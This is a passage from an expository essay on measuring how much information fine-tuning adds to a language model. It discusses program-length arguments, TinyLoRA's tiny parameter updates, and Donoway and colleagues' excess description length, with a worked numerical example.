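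A short program can also create a complex ability if it runs for long enough. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games without any human data. The rules of a game and AlphaZero's training algorithm are both simple to describe, so nearly all of its skill came from computation. Task complexity does not include running time, so playing such a game well would count as a simple task even without a pre-trained model.

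The same problem affects language models. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a model to solve factory puzzles in a programming language they had invented, which is one of the clearest cases of a model acquiring an ability. Given the starting model, a program could reproduce that result by storing the rules of the language, a puzzle generator, a checker and a reinforcement learning script. The program would probably be much shorter than the trained weights and might fit in a few kilobytes. Measured by program length, this new ability could look as superficial as a change of format.

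TinyLoRA's 208 bits are better evidence of an existing ability than 208 bits of text would be. Text can state almost any rule, but TinyLoRA's 13 numbers act through fixed random matrices, so they allow only a few changes to the model, and any useful one is there by chance. Since useful changes were found in several models, small changes that improve mathematical reasoning must be common, as one would expect if the models could already do most of that reasoning.

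Donoway and colleagues measure what a model absorbs from its training examples instead of the length of a program. Their excess description length compares the cost of predicting each example before training on it with the cost of predicting new examples afterwards:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up the model's loss on each of $n$ answers just before it learns from that answer. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four answers are 8, 4, 2 and 2 bits, and the average loss on new ones is then 1 bit, the model has absorbed $16 - 4 = 12$ bits. If the answers are coin tosses, the loss is 1 bit per answer before and after training, so the difference is zero.

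One example can be enough to select an existing ability. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A training example with the answer "yes" then provides 10 bits of information, enough to identify the right rule. This works only if the right rule is already among the 1,024.

Donoway and colleagues expect each example to add less information than the one before when tuning elicits an ability the model already has. When the model has to acquire a new skill with several parts, the amount per example may rise at first, because examples become more useful once the model has seen enough of the parts. *Bits That Count* reports both patterns in experiments on arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks.

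In the most convincing test, Donoway and colleagues controlled what the model knew beforehand. They report that teaching it multiplication first cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A low bit count can therefore indicate earlier learning, if researchers can compare it with the count for a similar model that lacks the ability. Large base models usually have no such counterpart, and the measure doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.
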